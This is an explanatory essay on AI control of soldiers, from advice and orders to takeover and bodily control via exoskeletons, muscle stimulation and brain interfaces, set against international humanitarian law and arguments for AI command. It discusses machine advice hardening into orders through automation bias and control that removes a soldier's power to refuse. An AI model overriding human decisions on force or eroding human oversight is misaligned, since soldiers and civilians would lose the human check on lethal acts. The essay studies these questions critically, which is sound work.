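# Should an AI Take Control of Soldiers? Machine Command, Incapacitated Soldiers and Human Control over Force

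## What it would mean for an AI to control a soldier

AI control of soldiers is the use of artificial intelligence to direct what soldiers do in combat or, in the most extreme case, to move their bodies for them. Most public debate about military AI has been about weapons, and whether a machine may select a target and fire on it without a human decision. Controlling a soldier is different because the software acts through a person, who can follow or refuse an instruction unless she is unconscious.

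In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect many future units to consist of people under the "control, supervision, or command" of AI. They use the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, as an image for a machine directing humans, and the centaur, which has a human head and torso on a horse's body, for humans directing machines.

"Should an AI control soldiers?" combines several questions. The answer depends heavily on how much the machine does, which could range from suggesting a route to a soldier to lifting her leg. It also depends on the act, since firing a rifle may kill someone while walking to cover harms nobody, and on the soldier's condition, since an alert soldier can object. Any machine that acts does so because a person arranged it, and that person might be the soldier herself, her commander or an engineer she has never met.

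In a hypothetical case, four soldiers are crossing open ground under fire. Each wears a headset that shares what its wearer sees with the others and with a central AI, and a powered suit, a motorised frame that can move the wearer's arms and legs. A blast knocks one soldier unconscious 300 metres from cover, but her suit and radio link still work. The central AI could leave her where she lies, walk her back, or have her suit keep firing.

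### Four degrees of control

Before the blast, the central AI might have given her advice, for example by marking a doorway on her headset as a likely firing position and leaving her to decide what to do. Advice becomes an order once the army expects her to obey. If an instruction on her display then directs her to move to the wall, she is accountable if she stays put. In a takeover, the software operates her equipment, such as by steering her vehicle or firing a mounted weapon. Under bodily control, the machine moves her limbs, and she walks whether or not she intends to.

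A shot at the same target can fall under either of the two higher degrees of control. It is takeover if software fires a gun fixed to the suit's shoulder, and bodily control if the suit raises the soldier's arm and closes her finger on a trigger.

An AI's advice can come to work like an order even if no rule requires soldiers to follow it. People tend to accept a machine's output over their own evidence, a habit that psychologists call automation bias, and the habit is strongest with machines that are usually right. Sparrow and Henschke add that an AI with many sensors may have a better view of the situation than the soldier, in which case a soldier who overrules it puts herself and her comrades at risk. They conclude that its advice will in time acquire "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers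 at the US Army's research laboratory, see a similar danger for commanders, because software that generates recommendations for them may narrow human oversight without anyone intending it. One can therefore tell advice from orders better by looking at what happens to a soldier who declines than by reading the label on the equipment.

The difference between orders and takeover is sharper. A soldier under orders can still refuse to shoot a child, whether a human or an AI gave the order. Takeover and bodily control remove that check, because her actions no longer depend on her will.

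Nobody can advise or order an unconscious soldier, because she cannot hear, so the two weakest degrees of control are unavailable. For the soldier in the open, the central AI can only do nothing with her or use one of the two strongest degrees. Incapacity takeover is machine control that begins only when a person is judged unable to act and ends when she recovers.

In an incapacity takeover, control passes from the human to the machine, at a moment when the decisions may be about life and death. Handovers usually go the other way. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone that surveys an area by itself until the person watching notices civilians below. The person then takes over because the task now involves a moral decision.

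### A central AI and software on one suit

A central AI is software that gathers data from many sensors and units and sends decisions back to them. Software that one soldier carries uses data from her own instruments, which might show that her pulse is weak and that the ground slopes left. A central AI might also have the view from a drone overhead, the positions of the other three soldiers, and the plans of a second unit about to cross the same field.

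The two can also differ in whom they serve. An engineer could build the software on a single suit solely to keep its wearer safe. A central AI allocates people and risks across a whole force, and the best plan for the other three soldiers may be bad for her. A fault in the central AI could also send all four the wrong way at once, whereas a fault in one suit endangers its wearer and those near her.

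A central AI depends on its communication links. Madison and colleagues expect future command to require combining many live streams of data and continuing to work when communications fail. Van Diggelen and colleagues list lost connections, whether from tunnels, buildings or enemy jamming, among the reasons armed forces want machines that can act without a remote operator. If a suit loses its radio link, it must either stop or follow instructions already stored in it, in which case software on one soldier's suit has taken over from the central AI. Any real system would probably combine central and local control.

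### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate military AI usually describe the human role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, sorted robotic weapons into three categories, and this classification is still in general use.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as when a drone fires only on a distant operator's command. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself and a person can stop it, as when a ship's gun shoots at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time. One example is a naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship, since whoever laid it may be hundreds of miles away.

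The presence of a human supervisor does not determine which category a weapon belongs to. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but supervised it so little that it was in effect acting alone. A sailor with half a second to react cannot effectively supervise the weapon.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the US Department of Defense should give up these terms. He traces the image to control engineering, where a 1965 review for NASA sorted systems by whether they had a human in the loop. That distinction suited simple machines, but he objects that whether someone is in the loop now depends on where one draws it. His example is a car that keeps its distance from the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, since he steers, sets the system and turns it off, but he is on the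 loop if it covers only keeping distance, which he just watches. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, describes the same ambiguity in a missile that steers by its own radar, where the pilot is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the flight.

This problem is acute with the powered suit. Suppose a commander switched on its automatic-return setting that morning. A human is in the loop if the loop covers the whole patrol, but not if it covers only the ten seconds after the blast. A claim that a human is in the loop is therefore of little use unless it specifies the action, since approving the walk back is different from approving each shot.

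Much of the confusion comes from timing. Van Diggelen and colleagues separate prior control, where people decide before the problem arises, from real-time control, where they decide as it arises. Prior control gives people time to think, but they know less about the situation they are deciding for. With real-time control they know the facts but may not have enough time. The setting on the suit is prior control, so its quality depends on how well someone that morning foresaw the field, the blast and the people nearby. The boundary between a machine that carries out a human decision and one that makes its own is also blurred, and Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that nobody can draw it exactly. A guided torpedo on its way to a chosen ship only carries out a decision, while an unmanned vessel instructed to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat has room to interpret its instructions.

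DiNapoli also objects that the loop terms set no standard for the quality of a person's involvement. Such a standard is usually called meaningful human control, and it requires a person to understand a use of force, decide on it and be able to stop it. Madison and colleagues write that someone who presses a button because a computer indicated it, without clearly understanding why, does not have an acceptable level of control.

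### Three rules for every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They are also customary law in every kind of armed conflict (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Main IHL rules governing hostilities*, 2017), so they apply to states that never joined the treaty.

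The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian. In *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the US Department of Defense likewise describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

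Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit of measurement. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a US colonel's account from Afghanistan, in which fighters shoot from the roof of a small apartment building and the soldiers below do not know whether families are inside. The soldiers can shell the building, go in, or withdraw. Each choice shifts danger between them and anyone inside, and the proportionality rule does not determine which choice is right.

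Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to make the other two rules effective. They include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and giving warning where circumstances permit. The attacker must stop the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

These duties bind people and states. The Protocol places the duty of distinction on "the Parties to the conflict" and the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and it obliges all combatants to comply with the law. A 2023 US directive takes the same approach to autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* notes that the directive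 holds the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to the law of war. Software has no legal duties of its own, and the Protocol does not specify who must call off an attack. That omission matters mainly when only software is monitoring the attack.

Lawyers disagree about how the rules apply to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch argued that a fully autonomous weapon could never comply with them, because a soldier has to read intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a dangerous enemy. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) counters that distinction regulates how weapons are used rather than the weapons themselves. On that view, whether an armed suit is lawful depends on who deploys it, where, against whom and with what care.

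### What the central AI could do with her

Leaving the soldier where she lies involves no machine control, but it is still a choice. Van Diggelen and colleagues include refraining from action among moral decisions. Refraining is dangerous here because she may bleed to death, or one of the other three may run out to fetch her. The question is what an army owes a wounded soldier once it has the means to move her.

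Walking her back controls her body without using force. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and a retreat is not one, so the three rules on attacks do not govern the walk itself. But the suit might worsen a spinal injury, and she might never have agreed to let a machine move her. Enemy soldiers who see her upright may also take her for a fighter, although the law protects people who are out of the fight because of their wounds (*hors de combat*).

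If her suit keeps firing, all three rules apply. They apply even if the aim is only to protect her, because the Protocol's definition covers violence "in offence or in defence". A suit that selected its own targets would also fit the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, and she would be inside it without being its operator.

An officer at a screen could approve every shot, which would put a human in the loop, but not the soldier whose arm was moving. A person's decision to use force and the soldier's consent to the use of her body are separate requirements, and a system can meet either without the other.

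There are four positions on cases like hers. AI command is the view that a central AI should direct soldiers in combat wherever it would do so better than human commanders. The incapacity position is that a machine may take control of a soldier only while she cannot act, and must give control back when she recovers. Supporters of a human decision want a person to decide on every use of force. The ICRC (2026) makes part of the same demand by asking states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. Those who put the soldier's own authority first hold that neither a machine nor an officer may control her body without her consent or make her act against her conscience.

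## How machines can direct or move a human body

A deliberate movement begins in the brain. The signal runs down the spinal cord and along a nerve to a muscle, which contracts and pulls on a bone. Machines can act at several points in this process. A headset shows the soldier information, and the soldier makes the movement. A magnetic coil or an implanted electrode stimulates the brain, electrodes on the skin make a muscle contract, and a motorised suit moves the limb from outside. The later in the process a machine acts, the less it depends on the wearer, so muscle stimulation and powered suits are the most likely ways to move someone who is unconscious.

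### Headsets

The US Army has been trying to equip its infantry with head-mounted computer displays since 2018, when it gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion over ten years. The headset, called the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), was a toughened device based on Microsoft's HoloLens goggles. According to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), the display combined thermal and low-light images with a compass and mapping software, and a radio passed data among soldiers in the same company. The Army also wanted a wireless link to send the picture from a rifle's sight to the display, so that a soldier could see where her weapon pointed without putting her eye to the sight.

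Nothing in this equipment acts on the body. It only adds markers and routes to what the soldier sees.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025), the Army bought 10,000 units of the first two versions of IVAS, which reportedly gave users headaches, eyestrain and nausea. In 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general warned that the programme could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system soldiers might not want to use. In April 2025 the Army let the defence company Anduril take over Microsoft's contract, and DOT&E reports that the Army does not intend to test, produce or field any version of IVAS.

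The replacement programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command, is still at the prototype stage. Anduril has a $159 million contract and the start-up Rivet has one for $195 million. *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army* (Taylor, 2026) reports a third, for $120.5 million, with Elbit Systems of America. In the summer of 2026, Anduril let Army Rangers try its first version, a pair of glasses with a fold-down night-vision bar. *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that an Anduril executive said this version was not the right solution for use at night. Anduril plans to deliver 170 prototypes of a new design, with tests from early 2027, and expects that the Army could choose a product in fiscal 2028. Rivet says it has delivered 70 pairs of smart glasses. These accounts come from companies competing for the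 same production contract, and in August Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to quote the Rangers' opinions.

The companies describe their headsets mostly as a source of advice. Terrill (2026), in *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech*, reports that Elbit's American business, renamed Twenty-Six Defense, says a soldier could use a drone's video to see behind a house and "cue a squad to a different location". In that example, a person moves the squad. Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026) explains that Rivet's long-term goal is also to keep humans in charge, with soldiers directing AI agents that control drones and robots. But Rivet's chief executive also describes the glasses as "putting eyes and ears on AI". A central AI that directed soldiers would need the same cameras, radio and display. The hardware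 for a centaur team would therefore work equally well for a minotaur team, and an army could switch from one to the other with new software and a new standing order.

Headsets can also mislead soldiers. The Congressional Research Service warns that an enemy who gained control of the IVAS headset system could distort the shared picture of the battlefield or make the system misidentify people, and soldiers might then kill comrades or civilians. The soldiers would still control their own muscles, but they would be acting on false markers.

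A headset cannot direct an unconscious wearer, though it can go on sending her comrades whatever its cameras see.

### Powered suits

A powered suit, or exoskeleton, adds force to the wearer's limbs. Most designs have sensors that measure how the body is moving, a controller that calculates how much force to add and when, and motors that supply it.

Researchers at Harvard's Wyss Institute built a soft exosuit for soldiers with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Boettner's *Multi-joint, personalized soft exosuit breaks new ground* describes the 2018 version, which has fabric around the waist, thighs and calves. Motors attached to a rucksack pull on cables that run through the fabric to the hips and ankles. When the wearer starts to walk, the suit measures the power at her ankles and gradually adjusts its pull until it finds the settings that suit her gait. Seven people used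 about 14.8% less energy walking with the suit on than without it, and about 22% less than when they wore it switched off. These figures imply that walking in a suit with a flat battery takes roughly 9% more energy than walking without one.

Soldiers also wore the suit over a 12-mile cross-country course. Conant (2017), in *Prototype exoskeleton suit would improve Soldiers' physical, mental performance*, quotes DARPA's programme manager as expecting such suits to take at least another five to ten years to be ready for the infantry.

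In all of these trials, the wearer was already walking. The suit timed its pull to steps she began, and she kept her own balance. A limp wearer has no gait for the suit to measure. She would also collapse, because the suit's fabric and cables can pull a leg forward but rely on her own skeleton and muscles to carry her weight.

A machine that walked an incapacitated soldier to cover would need a rigid frame with motors at the hips, knees and ankles, and something to hold her trunk and head upright. If she weighs 80 kilograms and carries 30 kilograms of equipment, one leg of the frame would have to support 110 kilograms, plus the machine's own weight, at every step.

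Balancing a human body is harder for a machine than supplying the strength to move it. A standing body stays up only while its centre of mass is above its feet, and in walking the body repeatedly starts to fall until the next step stops it. A conscious person constantly corrects her balance with her ankles, hips and arms, usually without noticing. When a person is limp, her arms swing and her trunk sags, which moves her centre of mass in ways the controller did not cause and has to detect. The controller would need to sense the tilt of her body, the angle of every joint and the pressure under each foot, then place the next step before she fell. On open ground after a blast, it would also have to deal with rubble and craters.

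Rehabilitation clinics come closer to this than armies do. They use rigid exoskeletons that move the legs of patients who cannot move them, and a few models balance without crutches. But these patients are awake, can say when something hurts, and can usually hold up their heads and upper bodies.

### Electrical muscle stimulation

Electrical muscle stimulation moves the body with the wearer's own muscles. Electrodes on the skin deliver a short pulse, the muscle underneath contracts, and the joint bends. The technique comes from rehabilitation medicine, where it restores movement lost after spinal cord injuries. Computer scientists have since used it to make healthy people drum in time or shake a can of spray paint.

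Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, asked 12 volunteers to tap a target on a screen as soon as it appeared. A stimulator bent the volunteer's ring finger at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. The muscle contracted less than 40 milliseconds after the command. After each tap, the volunteers rated their sense of agency, the feeling of having done something oneself, from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

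When the pulse came at the same moment as the target, the finger landed about 48 milliseconds later, whereas an unaided person needs about a quarter of a second. The volunteers hardly felt that they had done it, and their average score was 1.25. When the pulse came about 300 milliseconds after the target, the score rose to 6.81, but by then the machine saved no time. Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to this trade-off. With *g* as the number of milliseconds gained, it has the form

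*A* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*g* − *t*₀)))

where *A* is the sense of agency on a scale from 0 to 1, *k* (0.017) sets how steeply it falls, and *t*₀ (77.6 milliseconds) is the gain at which half of it is left. A gain of 160 milliseconds would leave about a fifth. The authors recommend a gain of about 80 milliseconds, which means triggering the muscle 160 milliseconds after the target appears.

At that timing, people often did not notice that the machine had moved them. One volunteer reported not feeling the stimulation at all in trials that had earned the top score, although the machine had been faster in many of them. In an inquiry into a shooting, a soldier might sincerely say that she fired even though a machine had closed her finger, so her account would be weak evidence of whether she or the machine fired.

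A second experiment, with 12 new volunteers, came closer to the case of the unconscious soldier. In one condition, Kasahara and colleagues told people to relax and let the machine do the tapping. The finger moved about as fast as when the person was also trying to tap, which indicates that the stimulation was producing the movement. The average agency score was 1.1. Stimulation can therefore move the finger of someone who isn't trying to move it, at least if the person is awake and sitting still with the hand supported.

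Six years later, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming a Rapid Shooter in a Game Using Embodied Electrical Muscle Stimulation*, applied the technique to a pistol-shooting game. Players had to shoot 50 enemies and spare 50 hostages while a stimulator moved the finger they used to click the mouse. The average response time of the nine players analysed fell from about 267 milliseconds without stimulation to between 205 and 216 milliseconds with a carefully timed pulse, and to about 116 milliseconds with a pulse at the instant an enemy appeared.

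The timed pulses considerably reduced the players' sense of agency, though less than immediate stimulation did. The average score was about 6.8 out of 7 without stimulation, a little over 4 with the timed pulses, and about 2.5 with the immediate one. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the timed pulses did not compromise the players' sense of agency.

The game also doesn't show that a machine can shoot well with a human hand. Its software had created the enemies and the hostages, so it already had a record of which were which. A machine on a battlefield would have to tell them apart using its sensors. Kasahara and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their volunteers no choice to make. In *myo action*, the slides for a talk, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ask what happens if the user decides not to hit, and object that earlier systems force one outcome on her. Their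 own system detects electrical activity in a muscle that the user has begun to move, then speeds up that movement. This protects a conscious user's decision, but the system does nothing for an unconscious user because she begins no movement.

The technique also has practical limits. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded three recruits because they could not place the electrodes well enough to get a precise tap. Kim and colleagues lost a player to failed calibration, and the best timing differed greatly between people, from a gain of 122 milliseconds to a loss of 4. They raised the current until the finger moved and checked that it did not hurt, which requires someone who can answer. They also note that too much stimulation can tire a muscle or impair voluntary control. Single pulses caused no measurable decline over a session in the tapping experiments, but a leg that has to carry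 a body needs long, repeated contractions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Electrical Stimulation Haptic Feedback in Human-Computer Interaction* (2025) lists discomfort, agency and the tuning of the signal as open problems. Some of the work it covers stimulates the legs, but mainly to give users of virtual reality a feeling of force or of walking, which is far short of making a person walk across a field.

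### Reading from the brain and writing to it

A brain-computer interface (BCI) can read signals from the brain and turn them into commands for a machine, or it can send signals into the brain. Only the second function could control a person, but public discussion of military BCIs often doesn't distinguish between them.

A device can read the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp or electrodes in the skull, and an algorithm then matches the pattern to an intention such as "move the drone up". Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, wrote on the ICRC's blog in 2025 that the United States and China are already field-testing such devices. She thinks they appeal to militaries because they are fast, since a system that detected a soldier's intention to dodge could start an evasive manoeuvre before the soldier's muscles responded.

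*Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* shows that decoding movements from the brain can be fast but error-prone. In this 2025 study, a man with paralysed arms and legs tried to click with different fingers and with his grip while a computer decoded the attempts from his brain activity. Clicks with his right index finger were the quickest, averaging 137 milliseconds, which is faster than most people can press a real button. The decoder detected 98.4% of the clicks he was supposed to make, but it also registered a click in roughly a quarter of the trials in which a tone told him to hold still. False clicks at that rate may be tolerable when using a computer mouse but would be disastrous when controlling a weapon's trigger.

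An unconscious soldier forms no intention to move, so a device that reads brain signals would have no command to pass on. Gielas describes passive BCIs that track stress, attention or fatigue, and a similar device might still help a central AI judge whether a soldier remained able to act.

Writing to the brain is less advanced. Gielas's example is a prosthetic arm that stimulates the brain area for touch, so that its user can feel how hard she is gripping. The user still decides what the arm does.

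Magnetic stimulation can go further and produce a movement. A coil against the head creates a brief magnetic field, which induces a current in the brain tissue beneath it. A strong enough pulse over the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand makes the hand twitch. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (2014), by Rao, Stocco and colleagues at the University of Washington, describes an experiment that used this effect. One person watched a computer game and imagined moving a hand to fire a cannon. Electrodes on that person's scalp picked up the signal, a computer sent it over the internet, and a coil made a second person's hand jerk onto a touchpad, firing the cannon. The second person could not see the game. Success varied widely among the three pairs who tried it.

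A human made the decision in that experiment, but the coil would have worked the same way if software had sent the signal. In that sense, the experiment demonstrated remote control of a human hand, but only a single twitch in a person sitting still with the coil in exactly the right place. Raising a rifle takes a coordinated sequence of contractions in the shoulder, arm and hand, which one coil over one patch of cortex cannot produce. Later work has aimed at assistance. *Primed Action* (Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes, 2025), for example, explores ways to speed up reactions through stimulation while leaving people with the sense that they acted.

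### Steered animals

Researchers have gone much further with animals, partly with military funding. In *Rat Navigation Guided by Remote Control* (2002), Talwar and colleagues implanted electrodes in rats' brains. An operator with a laptop signalled each turn by stimulating the area that registers touch on the left or right whiskers, then stimulated a reward centre when the rat obeyed. With these signals, the operator could guide the rats over obstacles and through unfamiliar ground. The method is closer to giving orders than to controlling the body, because the rat still chose its steps and might not follow an instruction that frightened it enough.

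Sato, Maharbiz and colleagues came closer to direct control in the DARPA-funded study *Remote Radio Control of Insect Flight* (2009). They fitted large beetles with radios and electrodes. Pulses to the brain started and stopped the wings, and pulses to a flight muscle on one side made the beetle turn.

A beetle of this kind is the closest working equivalent of a soldier whose body is controlled by a machine, but the method depends on the animal responding to its surroundings. The operator signals when to fly and which way to turn, while the beetle's nervous system beats the wings and keeps it level. The rat also finds its own footing. An unconscious soldier has lost these abilities, so the experiments are better evidence that a machine could steer a conscious person against her will than that it could move an unconscious one to safety.

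### How much control is possible now

Armies can already show soldiers a machine's advice on a display, although the US Army has not yet found a display it wants to field. A machine could give orders through the same equipment. Outside the infantry, some machines can take control from a person. The clearest example is aircraft that take over when the pilot is unconscious.

Machines have controlled the human body only in the laboratory and only in small movements, bending a finger or jerking a hand in seated volunteers who were awake and had consented. None of the suits, stimulators or brain devices described here has made an unconscious wearer walk or fight, and a combined system that could do so is conjecture.

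This affects what is likely to happen to the soldier lying 300 metres from cover. A suit that keeps firing is easier to build than one that walks her back. Software can operate a shoulder-mounted gun without using her body, but walking her back requires a machine that can balance a limp person on broken ground. An army that built the easier system first would have suits that could keep firing well before it had suits that could walk a soldier to cover.

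## The case for putting soldiers under AI command

Sparrow and Henschke base the case for AI command on the claim that computers are taking over the thinking in war faster than robots are taking over the physical work. They argue that armies will therefore need human bodies for longer than they need human commanders. Software can already choose a soldier's route, for example, but no machine can yet walk a limp soldier across a field.

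They disputed a more reassuring forecast by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the group that drafted the US directive on autonomous weapons.

### Scharre's centaurs

Scharre, who coined the phrase "centaur warfighting", argued that people directing machines would usually beat both people and machines working alone. Machines combine large amounts of data, react quickly and hit precisely, while people cope better with unexpected situations and can make moral judgements. In a passage that *Conscientious Centaurs* quotes, he wrote that a mixed team could have the "precision and reliability of automation" and keep the flexibility of human intelligence.

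His model is an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets, shells and mortar bombs. A radar and a computer direct it. It could fire without human help, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise each target to prevent friendly fire.

Scharre and Sparrow debated the idea in *AI* (2023), a US Army War College podcast. Sparrow called the centaur a reassuring image for officers because it implies that they will keep the work they value and give robots the drudgery. He thought civilian workplaces suggested the opposite.

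### Why machines would command first

Sparrow and Henschke start with the history of AI. The field's founders expected abstract reasoning to be the hard part, but computers turned out to be good at chess and calculation and bad at seeing, walking and handling objects, which children and animals do easily.

When a job involves both planning and physical work, employers have often automated the planning first. In Amazon's warehouses, products have no fixed place, and software stores them wherever workers can later collect them fastest. Workers could not find anything without the handheld devices that tell them where to go. In long-distance trucking, software assigns loads and routes to drivers, although many had expected people to tell self-driving lorries where to go. Sensors report how each driver drives, and some systems penalise drivers automatically.

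These examples show that machines can direct people profitably, but they are weaker evidence about combat. Amazon can record the position of every shelf, and nobody in the warehouse is trying to deceive the software. A worker who gets a bad instruction loses a few minutes, and she can resign.

In land warfare, people still have to haul and load ammunition, dig fortifications and clear buildings, often in mud or snow. Ships need people to load weapons and service engines. But software can combine pictures from drones, satellites and helmet cameras to find enemy vehicles almost as soon as they appear. Artillery is the clearest military example of this division of labour. A crew tows, places and loads the gun, while a computer ranks the targets and assigns them. If the computer also aims and fires, the crew does only the manual work. Sparrow and Henschke cite reports that Ukraine had already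 taken significant steps towards allocating targets this way.

Scharre and others object that choosing a target requires understanding context. Sparrow and Henschke answer that context often makes the choice easier, since every tank or submarine in a given area may be a lawful target, and software can tell a tank from a civilian vehicle. That answer works at sea or on an emptied battlefield, but it works badly in a town, where fighters and residents look alike. Towns are also where armies find human bodies hardest to replace, so the argument for machine command is weakest in some of the places where a machine would most need soldiers.

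The next claim is that teams led by machines would beat teams led by people. Officers often describe combat as a race to observe, orient, decide and act before the enemy does. If one side waits several seconds for a person's approval and its enemy does not, the enemy shoots first. Thomas Adams argued in 2001 that faster combat might leave armies little choice but to hand many decisions to computers.

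The most vivid evidence comes from games. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in the 1990s, the chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted matches between teams of humans and computers, and for a time such teams were the best players in the world. Scharre took his centaur image from them. In the US Army War College podcast, he conceded that chess programs have since become so good that a human partner adds nothing. He also described war games such as StarCraft II, where AI players moved their units so fast and precisely that developers had to slow the software down to make matches fair. Both sides in these games have the same units, so the advantage comes from command.

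But tired infantry do not move instantly and exactly as their commander wishes, as pieces in a game do. An AI that wins by dodging fire within milliseconds would lose much of its advantage if it had to send instructions to people and wait for them to act. An army that wanted to regain that advantage would have a reason to move from orders to takeover or bodily control. Sparrow and Henschke also accept that no simulation yet represents weapons, terrain and local populations accurately enough to train an AI general.

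In *AI, trust, and the war room*, the US Army officer and scholar Lushenko (2026) cites two studies in which centaurs, or teams of humans and machines, did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. These results undermine the assumption that combining humans and machines brings out the best in both, but they don't settle which should lead.

Sparrow and Henschke finally argue that a machine's advice can turn into orders, and they see this in Scharre's own example too. They suspect that if the person at the anti-rocket gun hardly ever overrules the computer, the supposed centaur is already a minotaur. In 2022 the US Army asked companies for software that would give its IVAS infantry headset target detection, tactical predictions and a "digital battlefield assistant". Sparrow and Henschke doubt that such software would remain an assistant for long.

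People could still be in charge higher up the chain of command. A human officer might command several AI squad leaders, and an elected government might set the war aims of an AI general. Whether a force is a centaur or a minotaur then depends on the level of command. Sparrow insists that people stay in charge at the highest level, because he thinks no country should start a war on a machine's decision.

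### Whether better robots weaken the argument

Robots have improved since Sparrow and Henschke wrote in 2023, but so has software. The language models that impressed Scharre and Sparrow that year are now several generations old. Sparrow and Henschke's premise compares the two rates of progress, so it would fail only if robots had advanced faster than software.

A more serious challenge is that armies are changing the task to suit the machine. Kirichenko (2025) reports that drones cause 70–80% of battlefield casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and that AI has raised the accuracy of strikes by small piloted drones from 30–50% to around 80%. Sparrow and Henschke grant that flying machines avoid most of the difficulties of moving over rough ground. A drone that carries its own explosive to a target also does much of a gun crew's work without the need for a robot that can load a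 gun.

Kirichenko adds that people remain crucial for logistics and for the final judgement. Ukraine's experience therefore only partly fits either forecast. Machines have taken over much of the physical work of striking, which Sparrow and Henschke expected to happen late, while people still play a large part in deciding.

Robots that could replace the infantry altogether would also not restore the centaur model, in which humans command machines. Sparrow and Henschke warn that software able to cope with rubble and confusion might also be better at strategy. An AI with good robots could therefore stop needing human soldiers and still keep command.

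### Fewer deaths and a better chance of victory

A case for AI command has to show that armies should adopt it, not only that they will. Besides their forecast, Sparrow and Henschke offer moral reasons, beginning with deaths by friendly fire.

Madison and colleagues recount such a case from the Battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003. American units were scattered and relied on radio without face-to-face briefings, and an A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines by mistake. A central AI that knew where the aircraft and the Marines were could have withheld the target. But a central AI also needs communications, which had broken down at Nasiriyah. A marker on the pilot's display might also have been enough, and it would have left the decision to the pilot. The case is good evidence for sharing positions among units, but it supports machine command mainly where people would have no time to look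 at the marker.

A second reason is that commanders and civilian society owe soldiers protection from unnecessary risk. An AI that found and ranked threats sooner would give the enemy fewer chances to fire. Sparrow and Henschke expect this benefit but do not measure it, and it may put other people at greater risk. A squad that shoots two seconds earlier is safer, but it has less time to notice that the figure in a doorway is a child.

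They also argue that a country fighting for a just cause has strong moral reasons to field the most powerful force it can. But an aggressor can buy the same software. If both sides adopt AI command, neither gains an advantage and both take on its moral drawbacks, so Sparrow and Henschke think states should consider whether a treaty against it is desirable or even feasible. Without a treaty, states face severe pressure to adopt it. Scharre pointed out that a company may go bankrupt if it rejects a useful technology, but a country that neglects its defence may cease to exist.

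He has also described the danger of yielding to that pressure. In an interview with the podcast host Rodriguez, he asked how anyone would control escalation or end a war fought at superhuman speed. An army under AI command could win more battles but find it harder to stop fighting.

### Arkin's argument about fear and anger

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, which would also help protect civilians and prisoners. Soldiers sometimes commit crimes out of fear, or out of rage after a friend's death, and a robot has neither emotion. It does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure a person is armed. It would not force new evidence to fit what it already expected, as people under stress tend to do. It could also watch the soldiers beside it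 and report abuses.

Arkin compared robots with real soldiers and did not claim that robots would be perfect. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) likewise compares humans with machines, and rejects both stubborn pessimism and blind optimism about the technology. It also concedes that the optimistic predictions almost always come from companies with money at stake.

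Arkin's argument is much weaker when the machine acts through a soldier. An AI that gives orders can decide not to target a house, but it cannot calm the frightened soldier holding the rifle. Takeover or bodily control would keep his fear from affecting the shot, but would also remove his power to refuse.

Holding fire is also more dangerous for soldiers than for robots. If a robot waits too long, its owner loses a machine. An AI that ordered soldiers to wait equally long would be risking their lives to protect civilians. That may sometimes be right, but it conflicts with the promise of less risk to one's own troops. A machine feels no anger, but it also lacks the pity that sometimes leads soldiers to spare people whom the law would allow them to kill.

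### Objections to serving under a machine

One fear is that an AI general would use soldiers as cannon fodder, perhaps to clear the way for a more powerful unmanned weapon. Sparrow and Henschke distinguish two worries here. The first is that the AI would waste lives, which is a doubt about its competence that a record of fewer deaths should ease. The second is an objection to a machine staking human lives at all, which no such record would answer.

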